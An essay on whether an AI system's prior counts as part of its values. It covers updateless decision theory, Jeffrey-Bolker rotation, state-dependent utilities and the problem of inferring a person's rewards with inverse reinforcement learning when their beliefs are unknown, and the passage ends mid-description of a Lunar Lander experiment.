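# Treating an AI system's prior as part of the values it must be aligned on

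## What a prior is, and why it might count as a value

A prior is the set of weights that an agent puts on possible worlds before it takes any evidence into account. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them. In standard decision theory, the agent should score each action by multiplying the utility of its outcome in each possible world by that world's weight and adding up the products, then take the action with the highest total. People usually treat an AI system's utility function as its values and its prior as its starting assumptions about the facts. On this view, making the system serve human values means working on the utility function, while choosing the prior is a problem in statistics.

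In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, proposed that the weights a prior gives to possible worlds may express how much the agent cares about each world, rather than how likely each one is. If that is even partly right, whoever picks a prior for an AI system is picking some of its values, and a system with the right utility function could still act against the people it serves. The proposal is disputed, and the ordinary view has a real attraction, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes in *Bayesian Mindset*. He says that people who reason with probabilities and utilities could tell which parts of a disagreement concern how the world is and which concern what they care about, and could then argue about the probabilities impersonally, with truth as the only aim. If Dai is right, the two are harder to separate, because a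 disagreement about probabilities may partly be about what people care about.

### Worlds, weights and updating

A possible world is one complete way that things might be. Four kinds of world matter to a woman who can look at a barometer before deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

| World | Prior weight | Weight after she sees a steady barometer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, barometer falling | 0.30 | 0 |
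| Rain, barometer steady | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Dry, barometer falling | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dry, barometer steady | 0.50 | 0.83 |

For her, a dry day without the umbrella has utility 10, a soaking has utility 0, and carrying the umbrella has utility 7 in any weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as a probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Before she looks at the barometer, she gives a dry day a probability of 0.6, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and carrying it has an expected utility of 7.

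She then looks at the barometer, which is steady. Updating means dropping the worlds that the evidence excludes and rescaling the weights of the rest so that they sum to 1 again. Philosophers call this rule conditionalization, and *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* lists it as one of the two standard norms for degrees of belief (the other is that they obey the probability axioms). Her two remaining weights, 0.10 and 0.50, become one sixth and five sixths. Leaving the umbrella now scores 8.3, so she leaves it. If the barometer had been falling, the chance of rain would have been three quarters, and she would have carried the umbrella.

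She could have reached the same behaviour without updating. Before looking at the barometer, she could list her policies, meaning rules that assign an act to each thing she might see, and score each one by the prior. "Always carry" gets 7, "always leave" gets 6, "carry if falling, leave if steady" gets 7.8, and the reverse gets 5.2. The best policy is the one updating recommended. What she would do on seeing a falling barometer has no effect on what happens to her in the steady worlds, so each policy's score is a sum with one part for each reading, and she can maximize each part separately. When she updates, rescaling multiplies a whole part by a constant, which cannot change the best act within it.

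### When updating and the best policy disagree

The two methods can give different answers when an agent's act in one world affects what it receives in another. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard example. Omega, who is always honest and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

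An agent that updates drops the heads world. Paying now loses $100, refusing loses nothing, and so it refuses. Scored by the prior, a policy of paying is worth −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Nesov closes off the easy ways out: the offer will never come again, so the agent has no reputation to protect, and it hears of the game only after the toss, so it cannot sign a contract beforehand that would force it to pay. (One way out stays open. An agent that suspects it may itself be the copy inside Omega's simulation has an ordinary reason to pay, and the usual analysis assumes that it has no such suspicion.)

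Dai's answer came in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and acquired the name updateless decision theory, or UDT: the agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior, without updating first. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with the two leading rivals, causal and evidential decision theory, which both pick the best act by the agent's beliefs after the evidence. In this case both refuse to pay, though an agent following either could have seen beforehand the value of agreeing. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure formally. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

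EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the ways in which the worlds might run, M(*f*, *E*) is the weight of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U is the utility function. It finds the mapping with the highest score and only then reads its input and returns the output that the mapping assigns.

Dai's first version scored one act at a time rather than whole mappings, or policies, and the wiki entry describes a case where this can fail. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that scores single acts may choose $10 because it expects that it would have chosen $10 in the other case too, while an agent that scores policies always chooses $20.

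A UDT agent still responds to evidence. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent must state a probability of red before each draw, and its answers are scored by a logarithmic rule. The best policy is to give the share of red among the remaining balls (5/10 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red), which is what a Bayesian who updates would say. Although the agent's acts depend on what it sees, the weights it uses to score them never change, which is why the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) remarks that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". Researchers still work with the theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of it to find out when an agent would keep its own properties over time.

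An updateless agent's prior still determines what it does after it sees the evidence. For example, a reader objected to Nesov's case by imagining a rival being, "No-mega", that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*, then on Nesov's figures a refuser expects $10,000 × *p* and a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − *p*). Paying has the higher expected value only if *p* is below about one third. An updateless agent still counts the worlds with No-mega after it meets Omega, so whether it hands over the $100 depends on the probability its prior gave to No-mega.

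The agent that pays on tails knows that the coin landed tails, so the weight of 0.5 it still gives to heads is not its current belief. The weight may be the probability the agent would have given to heads before the toss, which it still acts on because it wants to be the kind of agent that gets the $10,000. Alternatively, the agent could still care what happens in the heads world, with 0.5 representing how much it cares.

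### What the weights could mean

Four months after introducing UDT, Dai described four interpretations of the weights in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). He had considered or held all four, and he explained the problems he found with each.

1. Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one. Dai takes this to be the mainstream view. But which world gets to be real looks arbitrary. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be here, and we know nothing about the process that made one world real, so we have nothing to set the weights by.
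2. All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the thinker is in. Before any observation there seems to be no reason to favour one world over another, yet the weights cannot all be equal. In the comments Dai gives the reason: suppose there is one world for each whole number. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero add up to zero. Neither gives 1.
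3. Possible worlds differ in how real they are, and probabilities measure the amount of reality, or "reality fluid", in each. Which worlds get more again looks arbitrary, and again nobody has information about how the fluid came to be shared out.
4. All possible worlds are real, and probabilities represent how much the thinker cares about each. This too looks arbitrary, though Dai thinks it may matter less here, because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

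Dai sees the same difficulty in all four. A prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. Even the mathematically natural candidates depend on an earlier choice, such as which programming language to measure simplicity in. Humans may start with useful information from evolution, but he argues that this doesn't remove the difficulty. If we can trust that information, it is because evolution worked roughly like an updating process, which must have had a prior of its own.

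He leans toward the caring reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best, and because it fits UDT, in which updating is only an approximation that works in most situations. He notes that this adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", where it may never get solved. The argument also shows only where an arbitrary choice would be easiest to accept. Someone who thinks that rationality does constrain priors, in a way nobody has yet written down, can reject the premise that the choice is arbitrary.

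One of Dai's readers asked whether, if the weights are a matter of caring, the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist is just taste. Dai replied that rationality plays no part in choosing the initial weights, and that the job would be "handed over to moral philosophy", as the choice of a utility function already is. He does not think this makes every belief acceptable, since moral philosophy also has arguments, though weaker ones. The reader then asked why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, with all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If he would not, he already cares more about simple, lawful worlds than about ones where he gets lucky.

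The critic granted the point but kept a doubt that I think deserves to be stated in full. He had tried wishing when he was younger, and it had failed. On the ordinary view, this is evidence about which world he lives in. A defender of the caring reading can answer that his memories also fit worlds in which wishes fail until today and work from tomorrow, so they are evidence against wishing only for someone whose prior already favours regular worlds. That answer is correct, but the ordinary view can accept it too. Both sides need a prior that favours regularity, and they disagree about whether such a prior can be mistaken.

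Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, holds the caring view outright. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* he describes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and says that he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. He maintains that people can still be wrong on this view. Readers of the essay were unconvinced, and asked whether God exists with probability 1 for someone who cares only about universes in which God exists. In everyday speech the answer is clearly no, but "caring" in this debate is a technical term for the factor by which an agent multiplies a world's utility when it decides, which may not match anything the agent feels.

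### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that priors are values may mean any of three things.

They may mean that an agent's choices do not show which part of its preferences is prior and which is utility. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a simple case. April thinks that research on AI alignment has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% and the value at 100 trillion lives. Both expect the research to save the equivalent of 1 billion lives, so both fund it, and their donations do not reveal that April is more hopeful about the research and Autumn has larger moral ambitions. A side bet on whether the research will work may not separate them either, because their willingness to bet also depends on how much they value the stakes. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities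 are not the right concept*, points out that a person might turn down ten dollars payable in the event of hyperinflation because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing, rather than because hyperinflation is unlikely. How far beliefs and values can be separated is a mathematical question, which Dai had already raised in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), crediting Nesov with the observation that one can mix the two parts of an agent's preferences until it is no longer clear which are the beliefs.

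A bolder and more contested claim is that no fact makes one prior correct. Dai's argument from arbitrariness supports it. So, in a different way, does the philosopher of science John Norton in *Why Not Bayes*, where he argues that there are no universal rules of inductive inference and expects many Bayesians to think him mistaken. But the claim conflicts with a strong intuition. Matolcsi imagines a man who gives a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, and cannot dismiss this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. He then looks for a formal prior that would prove the man wrong and concludes that none of the candidates will do. He decides to keep probabilities for everyday questions and give them up for exotic ones, such as whether we live in a simulation. These arguments also leave open a middle position, that some priors are mistaken and several are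 not.

The remaining claim is that people have reason to want their own prior used, even if priors are only beliefs. It does not depend on whether a correct prior exists. Suppose the woman with the umbrella has a helper who shares her utilities exactly but has a different prior. The helper gives a weight of 0.30 to rain with a steady barometer, where she gives 0.10, and 0.30 to a dry day with a steady barometer, where she gives 0.50. After a steady reading, the helper puts the chance of rain at one half and brings the umbrella, as it also does after a falling reading. By her weights, always bringing the umbrella is worth 7, while her own policy was worth 7.8. She therefore expects to lose 0.8 by letting the helper decide, whether her 0.10 is an opinion about the weather or a measure of her concern for rainy worlds. She might still let it decide if she thought it knew more about barometers,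 but she would be relying on her own prior to judge that it did.

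## One agent described by two different priors

*Policy Alignment*, by Abram Demski, describes an agent that wants as much love in the universe as possible and keeps acting as though love is real, however strong the evidence becomes that it isn't. The agent's prior may give almost no weight to worlds without love, or the agent may consider such worlds plausible but have no preferences about what happens in them. Demski argues that nothing the agent chooses could show which explanation is right.

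As with April and Autumn, the two donors to alignment research, only the product of prior and concern affects the choice, so a tiny prior can stand in for an equally tiny concern. Giving lovelessness a prior of one in a million and caring about all worlds equally is equivalent to giving it even odds and having about a millionth of the concern for loveless worlds. In either case, strong enough evidence of lovelessness would change the agent's behaviour. If the agent cared nothing about loveless worlds, no evidence would change its behaviour, just as if it had given lovelessness a prior of zero.

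### The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

Demski uses the name Jeffrey-Bolker rotation for a transformation that changes an agent's probabilities and utilities together and leaves all its preferences the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found it in the 1960s, and Nesov arrived at the same idea in 2009. In Jeffrey's theory an agent ranks events, which are sets of possible worlds, and its own acts are events like any others. P(X) is the probability of an event X. V(X) is its value, meaning the average utility of the worlds in X, weighted by their probabilities. The transformation replaces P and V with

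P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants. They must satisfy ad − bc > 0, and cV(X) + d must be positive for every event that has a positive probability. For the set of all worlds, cV + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. If c is zero, the probabilities stay as they were and the values merely change scale, as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other c moves part of what V expressed into P.

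Suppose two events, A and B, cover all the possibilities. The agent gives each a probability of 1/2 and values A at 1 and B at −1. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 gives the following result.

| Event | P | V | P × V | P′ | V′ | P′ × V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |

Under the original numbers, the agent considers A and B equally likely and finds A as good as B is bad. Under the new numbers, it is fairly confident that A will happen, and it considers A mildly good and B very bad. Setting c to −1/2 instead makes the agent a pessimist that assigns A a probability of 1/4. If every event's value is between −1 and 1, inclusive, c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, so the agent's probability for A can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

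To see why the preferences survive, write Q(X) for the product P(X)V(X). Multiplying out the two formulas gives P′ = dP + cQ and Q′ = bP + aQ. (The products in the table didn't change because a was 1 and b was 0. With other constants they can change too.) P and Q both add up over events that do not overlap, so P′ and Q′ do as well. This means that P′ obeys the rules of probability, and the new value of an event is still the average of the new values of its parts. Now take two events with old values v and w. The difference between their new values is

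(ad − bc)(v − w) / ((cv + d)(cw + d)).

The conditions on the constants make everything here positive except v − w, so whichever event the agent preferred before, it still prefers.

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski gives a geometric version, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow that runs P units across and Q units up, and the arrow's slope is the event's value. The transformation turns or stretches the whole diagram without flipping it over, so steeper arrows stay steeper. Evidence doesn't separate the two descriptions either, because the slopes still have the same order in both after updating.

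This kind of shift has limits. If an agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower bound, P is fixed, because any c other than zero would make some probability negative. An event whose value equals that of the whole set of worlds also keeps its old probability, because cV + d is 1 for that event. So if the agent has nothing at stake in the toss of a fair coin, heads has a probability of 1/2 in every one of these descriptions.

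A rotated description can also be very odd, because an agent's choice can become evidence about something it was independent of in the original description. Demski imagines a traveller at a fork who thinks two worlds equally likely, whichever path he takes. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The left path is worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25, so the traveller goes left. Jeffrey's theory also needs a probability for the traveller's choice, which can be 1/2 for each path. After rotation with the same constants as in the table, left is worth 2/9 and right −2/7, so he still goes left. But the probability of Left World is now 2/3 if he goes left and 2/7 if he goes right.

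One of Demski's readers asked how such a correlation could arise. Demski agreed that it was weird but considered it a counterintuitive fact about Jeffrey's theory, and he called axioms that exclude it, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, "cheating". I don't think that complaint settles the matter. Someone who knows that the traveller's choice has no connection with the city's location has a reason to prefer the original description. However, that reason comes from knowledge about the world and the traveller's place in it, which the traveller's ranking of events does not supply.

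### The man with a sick wife

In Savage's 1954 theory, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and the probability of a state does not depend on the act. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts obey his axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, with one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale. This uniqueness depends on the assumption that each consequence has the same utility in every state.

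Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, describes a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr. Smith and supposes that he is a surgeon. His wife wants his opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

Mr. Smith thinks that Mrs. Smith is as likely to live as to die. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much. A dollar that he receives if she lives therefore adds 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to his expected utility, and a dollar that he receives if she dies adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so he values the first dollar twice as much. A decision theorist who assumes that a dollar has the same utility either way will conclude from his bets that he gives her a 2/3 chance of living, and will give Mrs. Smith an answer that is too hopeful. The theorist cannot detect the mistake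 from the bets, because they obey all of Savage's axioms.

Baccelli considers other ways Mr. Smith might react. If losing his wife would make him more cautious about money, his bets would reveal the problem by violating one of Savage's axioms. In Baccelli's example, Mr. Smith can bet on his wife's death or on some event with a one-in-ten chance in which she lives. He would prefer the second bet if the prize were $100, but the bet on her death if it were $9. If he would be so devastated that no sum of money mattered to him, he would see no point in any prize payable on her death. As with the agent that has no interest in loveless worlds, by Savage's method we would then conclude that he thinks her death impossible.

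Savage replied that the case was misdescribed, because "$50 and the operation has succeeded" is a different consequence from "$50 and the operation has failed", and each can have its own fixed utility. This is a natural way to describe a grieving man, but Baccelli raises two objections. First, Savage's theory needs preferences among all combinations of states and consequences, which would now include an act that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in states where the operation fails. Second, the reply would explain away every case of a utility that depends on the state, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that a person's health affects how much money is worth to him.

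The general problem takes one line of algebra. Let p(s) be the probability of a state s, and u(x) the utility of a consequence x. Choose any other probability function q that gives every state a positive weight, and define a new utility for each state:

vₛ(x) = (p(s) / q(s)) × u(x).

Then q(s)vₛ(x) = p(s)u(x), so every act gets the same score as before. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that one could give the same prior to all agents who obey Savage's axioms, however differently they behave, and put all the differences into their utilities. Jeffrey's agents allow less freedom, because they also rank the states themselves. Savage's agents rank only acts, so they never have to say whether they would rather the operation succeeded. Baccelli also notes that an agent's choices reveal a good deal about its desires but very little about its beliefs, since the new utilities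 rank the consequences within each state, and the differences between them, just as the old ones did.

Betting in something of constant value may not avoid this, because it can be hard to say what has constant value. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows the difficulty with an example about two currencies. Suppose that a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen, and that an agent treats these as equally likely and values a dollar the same in both states. A yen is then worth twice as much in dollars in the first state as in the second. If the same agent bets in yen, an observer who assumes that the yen has a constant value will infer probabilities of 2/3 for the first state and 1/3 for the second. Either currency can serve as the fixed standard, and the inferred prior is unique only once one of them has been chosen.

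A reader of Demski's essay gives an everyday example of this kind of redescription, the risk-neutral probabilities that traders use to price derivatives. Investors will pay extra for an asset that pays out in a crash, because they expect to need the money more then. We get the same prices whether we describe them as valuing money more in a crash, or as valuing it equally in all states but assigning a crash a higher probability than they actually do.

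### From choices to beliefs

None of this shows that Mr. Smith has no opinion about the operation. Baccelli supposes that he has one, then asks whether Smith's bets could reveal it. To conclude that there is no fact about an agent's prior, one needs the further premise that beliefs are only a way of summarizing preferences. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* calls philosophers who hold this view constructivists, because they regard probabilities as a mathematical construction from preferences. But one can accept all the mathematics and reject the premise. The economist Edi Karni allows in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that beliefs may be a real psychological phenomenon that a probability function measures. He objects that choices cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are the right ones.

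Mrs. Smith could skip the bets and ask her husband what he thinks her chances are. He could notice by introspection that he thinks she is about as likely to live as to die, and that he dreads one outcome. Joyce (1999) bases decision theory on judgments of probability like these together with preferences, instead of on preferences alone. Demski denies that asking helps. He told a reader that none of his own choices, including the preferences he states, could distinguish a small probability from a small degree of caring. That is true of preferences, whether stated or acted on. But "I think it's fifty-fifty" states a belief, and it is evidence about the speaker's prior unless we treat it as another act chosen for its consequences. People do misreport their beliefs, and introspection is probably more reliable about the chances of an operation than about whether one finds a loveless universe improbable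 or unimportant.

One can also ask about preferences that no choice could reveal. In Karni and David Schmeidler's method, Mr. Smith compares imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$100 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies". Each lottery has stated probabilities, so his own beliefs don't affect the comparison. His answers show that a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. His real bets gave products of probability and utility of 1/2 if she lives and 1/4 if she dies. Dividing these by the utilities, 1 and 1/2, gives a probability of 1/2 for each case, which is what he believes.

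In the extreme case, the same question would separate the two readings of Demski's agent. Suppose it is certain that love is not real, and ask whether the agent still prefers some outcomes to others. If it does, it had ruled out such worlds. If it doesn't, it never cared about them, and its answers leave their probability open. This method needs evidence beyond the agent's choices, since nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between his wife's certain survival and her certain death. Baccelli argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that any complete solution needs such evidence when the agent cannot influence the event in question. Specialists had usually held that the problem has no solution at all in such cases, a view that Baccelli also disputes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019).

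For a machine, a more direct route may be to look inside. One program could store the numbers P and V from the table above, and another could store P′ and V′. They would always act alike, but a programmer could tell them apart by reading the stored numbers. It is less clear that this would show what each program believes. Both programs update their probabilities on evidence and keep the utilities of individual worlds fixed, so both pass the natural test that evidence changes beliefs but not basic desires. One would have to look at how else each program uses the numbers, for instance whether it also uses them to predict what its sensors will detect. A system that keeps no separate record of probabilities and utilities would be even harder to interpret, which matters for algorithms that try to infer people's beliefs and goals from their behaviour.

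The last option is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Karni describes this assumption as "devoid of behavioral content", since Savage's axioms do not imply it and no choice could refute it. It may still be reasonable. Hardly anyone values a dollar differently depending on how a coin lands, so an observer who treats bets on coins as evidence of belief will seldom be wrong. The assumption looks much weaker for the events discussed here, such as the death of a wife or the absence of love from the universe, because they change the value of everything else. A prior over possible worlds has to give weights to such events.

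### Probability and utility on equal terms

In *Bayesian Utility* (2009), Nesov writes the expected utility of an event as a ratio, Q(A)/P(A), where Q is the product of probability and utility above, rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms lead to a ratio of the same form. Q, which Nesov calls "shouldness", now looks just like a second probability function, and one can update it on evidence in the same way as P. Since P and Q can be mixed without changing any preference, he says that there is "nothing inherently 'epistemic' about P". He concludes that both are data about what the agent prefers, and so choosing a prior is part of spelling out values, which is a stronger conclusion than the mathematics requires.

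Several of Demski's readers resisted this idea. One called the rotation a cool mathematical trick and asked why it should be anything more. Another preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on consistent reasoning before introducing utility. Jaynes's approach gives probability a role apart from choice, but P′ obeys the same rules as P, so the rules alone don't determine which is the agent's real prior.

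Nesov's symmetry also gives less support than it may seem to for the claim that priors are values. If probability and utility are on equal terms, one could as well say that utilities are partly beliefs. His position also doesn't make the prior a free choice, as he shows with an example of three outcomes. In a variant with simpler numbers, *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and utilities 3, 2 and 0. The agent prefers *a* to *b*. It also prefers "*b* or *c*" (expected utility about 1.1) to "*a* or *c*" (0.6), because *a* is so unlikely that "*a* or *c*" nearly always means *c*. An agent with equal probabilities for the three outcomes could not have both preferences, whatever its utilities were, because if it preferred *a* to *b* it would also prefer "*a* or *c*" to "*b* or *c*". An observer who knows all of an agent's preferences can therefore rule out many priors for that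 agent. A new AI system has no such preferences for its designer to consult, so on Nesov's view the designer would have to look for them in the people the system is meant to serve.

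## Learning what people want when their beliefs are unknown

A man carries an umbrella whenever the probability he assigns to rain, multiplied by how much he would mind getting wet, is more than 1, which is how much he minds carrying it. An AI system watches him to learn what he wants, so that it can advise him. It infers from the heaviest umbrella he is willing to carry that the product is 1.2. He may think that rain has a probability of 0.2 and mind getting wet by 6, or he may think that it has a probability of 0.6 and mind getting wet by 2. He would do the same thing every morning in either case.

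The AI has better weather data and puts the chance of rain at 0.4. If it keeps the man's dislike of getting wet and substitutes its own probability, the first pair gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the second gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. It should tell him to take the umbrella if the first pair is correct and to leave it at home if the second is. Even if the AI is right about the weather, its advice depends on which pair is correct, and the man's behaviour did not reveal that.

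If *p* is the man's own probability of rain, his loss from a soaking is 1.2/*p*, and the AI's score for the umbrella is 0.4 × 1.2/*p*, or 0.48/*p*. This is above 1 whenever *p* is below 0.48. So the less the man expects rain, the more strongly the AI should urge him to take the umbrella, because someone who carries one when he thinks rain is unlikely must hate getting wet.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

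In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent might take, and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding the reward function that would explain given behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalized the problem in 2000, and economists study a closely related one called dynamic discrete choice.

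Besides the behaviour, an observer needs transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next situation after each possible action, and a model of how the person gets from rewards to actions. In the simplest model, the person always chooses the best action. The two common alternatives allow for some random error, but the person still chooses better actions more often.

Most methods assume that the person knows the true transition probabilities. In the umbrella case, the AI would assume that the man shares its figure of 0.4 and would put his dislike of a soaking at 3. Since 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, it would recommend what he already does, and nobody would notice a problem. The mistake matters once the forecast changes. On a day when the AI puts the chance of rain at 0.25, it calculates an expected loss of 0.75 from getting wet and tells him to leave the umbrella. If his dislike of a soaking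 is really 6, the expected loss is 1.5 and he should have taken it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, warns more generally that when a model leaves out part of a traveller's situation, the learned reward can absorb the traveller's beliefs.

### What behaviour leaves open

Knowing the man's probability would still not reveal everything about his values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave a person's behaviour the same, even with unlimited data. One of them, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward constant:

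E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)],

where s is the situation, a the action, and S′ the uncertain next situation.

Suppose the AI knows that the man's probability of rain is 0.2. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected reward of −1.2 for him, which could come from −6 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. It could also come from 1.6 on a wet day and −1.9 on a dry one, since 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.9 = −1.2. A man with this second set of rewards enjoys the rain and feels foolish without his umbrella in the sun. At the AI's probability of 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 2.4 for the first man and 0.5 for the second, so they need opposite advice. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the old and new transition probabilities differ, rewards that fit the old behaviour can give the action any expected reward under the new probabilities.

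The other change that matters here, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving, adjusted for delay. It is harmless as long as the person and the AI discount the future at the same rate. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping, no matter how rich the data is, even when rewards depend only on the situation and the action.

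In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied what happens when the observer is slightly wrong about the probabilities the person acts on. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where two functions are close only if acting on one loses little by the standard of the other. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the observer's probabilities can put the learned reward 0.5 away from the true one, at which point the two have almost nothing in common.

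These results describe the worst case, and they depend on letting the reward vary freely with the outcome. An observer can estimate the man's values much better if it knows that going without an umbrella on a dry day does him no harm. If the man's probability of rain is 0.2 and the observer assumes 0.25, it infers a loss of 4.8 instead of 6, which is a tolerable mistake. Skalse and Abate also show that every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies correctly if the person's errors follow one of the two noisy models and the AI acts under the same probabilities and discount rate that it learned from. Problems arise when the AI uses the learned values with different probabilities, which it does whenever it replaces a person's beliefs with its own.

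### When the person may also be irrational

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer also has to work out how well a person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the person's planner, which includes biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. They point out that any reward function fits any behaviour given the right planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

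The usual remedy would be to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the man wants nothing and acts from habit. In the second, he wants only to do whatever he does, and succeeds every time. In the third, he wants the opposite of everything he does and always fails. A program that already contains his behaviour needs only a few more lines to express any of these. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the man wants to get soaked and reliably chooses the action that will disappoint him.

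Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The restriction is needed because someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest program. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the absurd explanations fit those too. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. Since people often agree about what others want, they think people must already share some of these assumptions.

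An assumption that rules out the man who longs to be soaked does not tell the AI whether the man with the umbrella thinks the probability of rain is 0.2 or 0.6. He would not be irrational in either case, and a program that combines a probability of 0.2 with a value of 6 for staying dry is about as long as one that combines 0.6 with 2. Demski makes this point about Armstrong's work in *Policy Alignment*, citing Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

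An observer could instead assign a probability to every combination of goal and belief, and update on what the person does. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a model of this kind. Leaving out the way things change over time, the rule is

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief).

The last factor is the same for both umbrella pairs. If the AI starts out thinking (0.2, 6) is three times as likely as (0.6, 2), it will still think so after a thousand mornings. Its conclusion about what the man wants therefore depends partly on its own prior about him.

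### Finding the beliefs first

The ambiguity between beliefs and goals shrinks if the observer already knows one of them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this to infer both in two steps. They first watch someone attempt tasks with known goals, and look for the beliefs about the effects of actions that would make the person's choices nearly optimal. They then assume the person holds the same beliefs on tasks with unknown goals, and infer what the person is trying to do. The first step needs several tasks, because behavior on a single task can always be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

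Reddy and colleagues tested the full procedure on simulated people in a grid of 49 squares. Each person was wrong about what the four movement keys did. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that people knew what the keys did, learned the wrong rewards. When the researchers estimated the mistaken beliefs first, the same method learned accurate rewards. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

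They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, here at one of nine possible sites. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between people. The players crashed a lot, as if they underestimated gravity. Of the versions of the game's physics that the researchers tried, one slower than the real game best explained the players' choices. For each key press, the assistant worked out where the craft would have gone under the slower physics and chose the action that would take it there in the real game.

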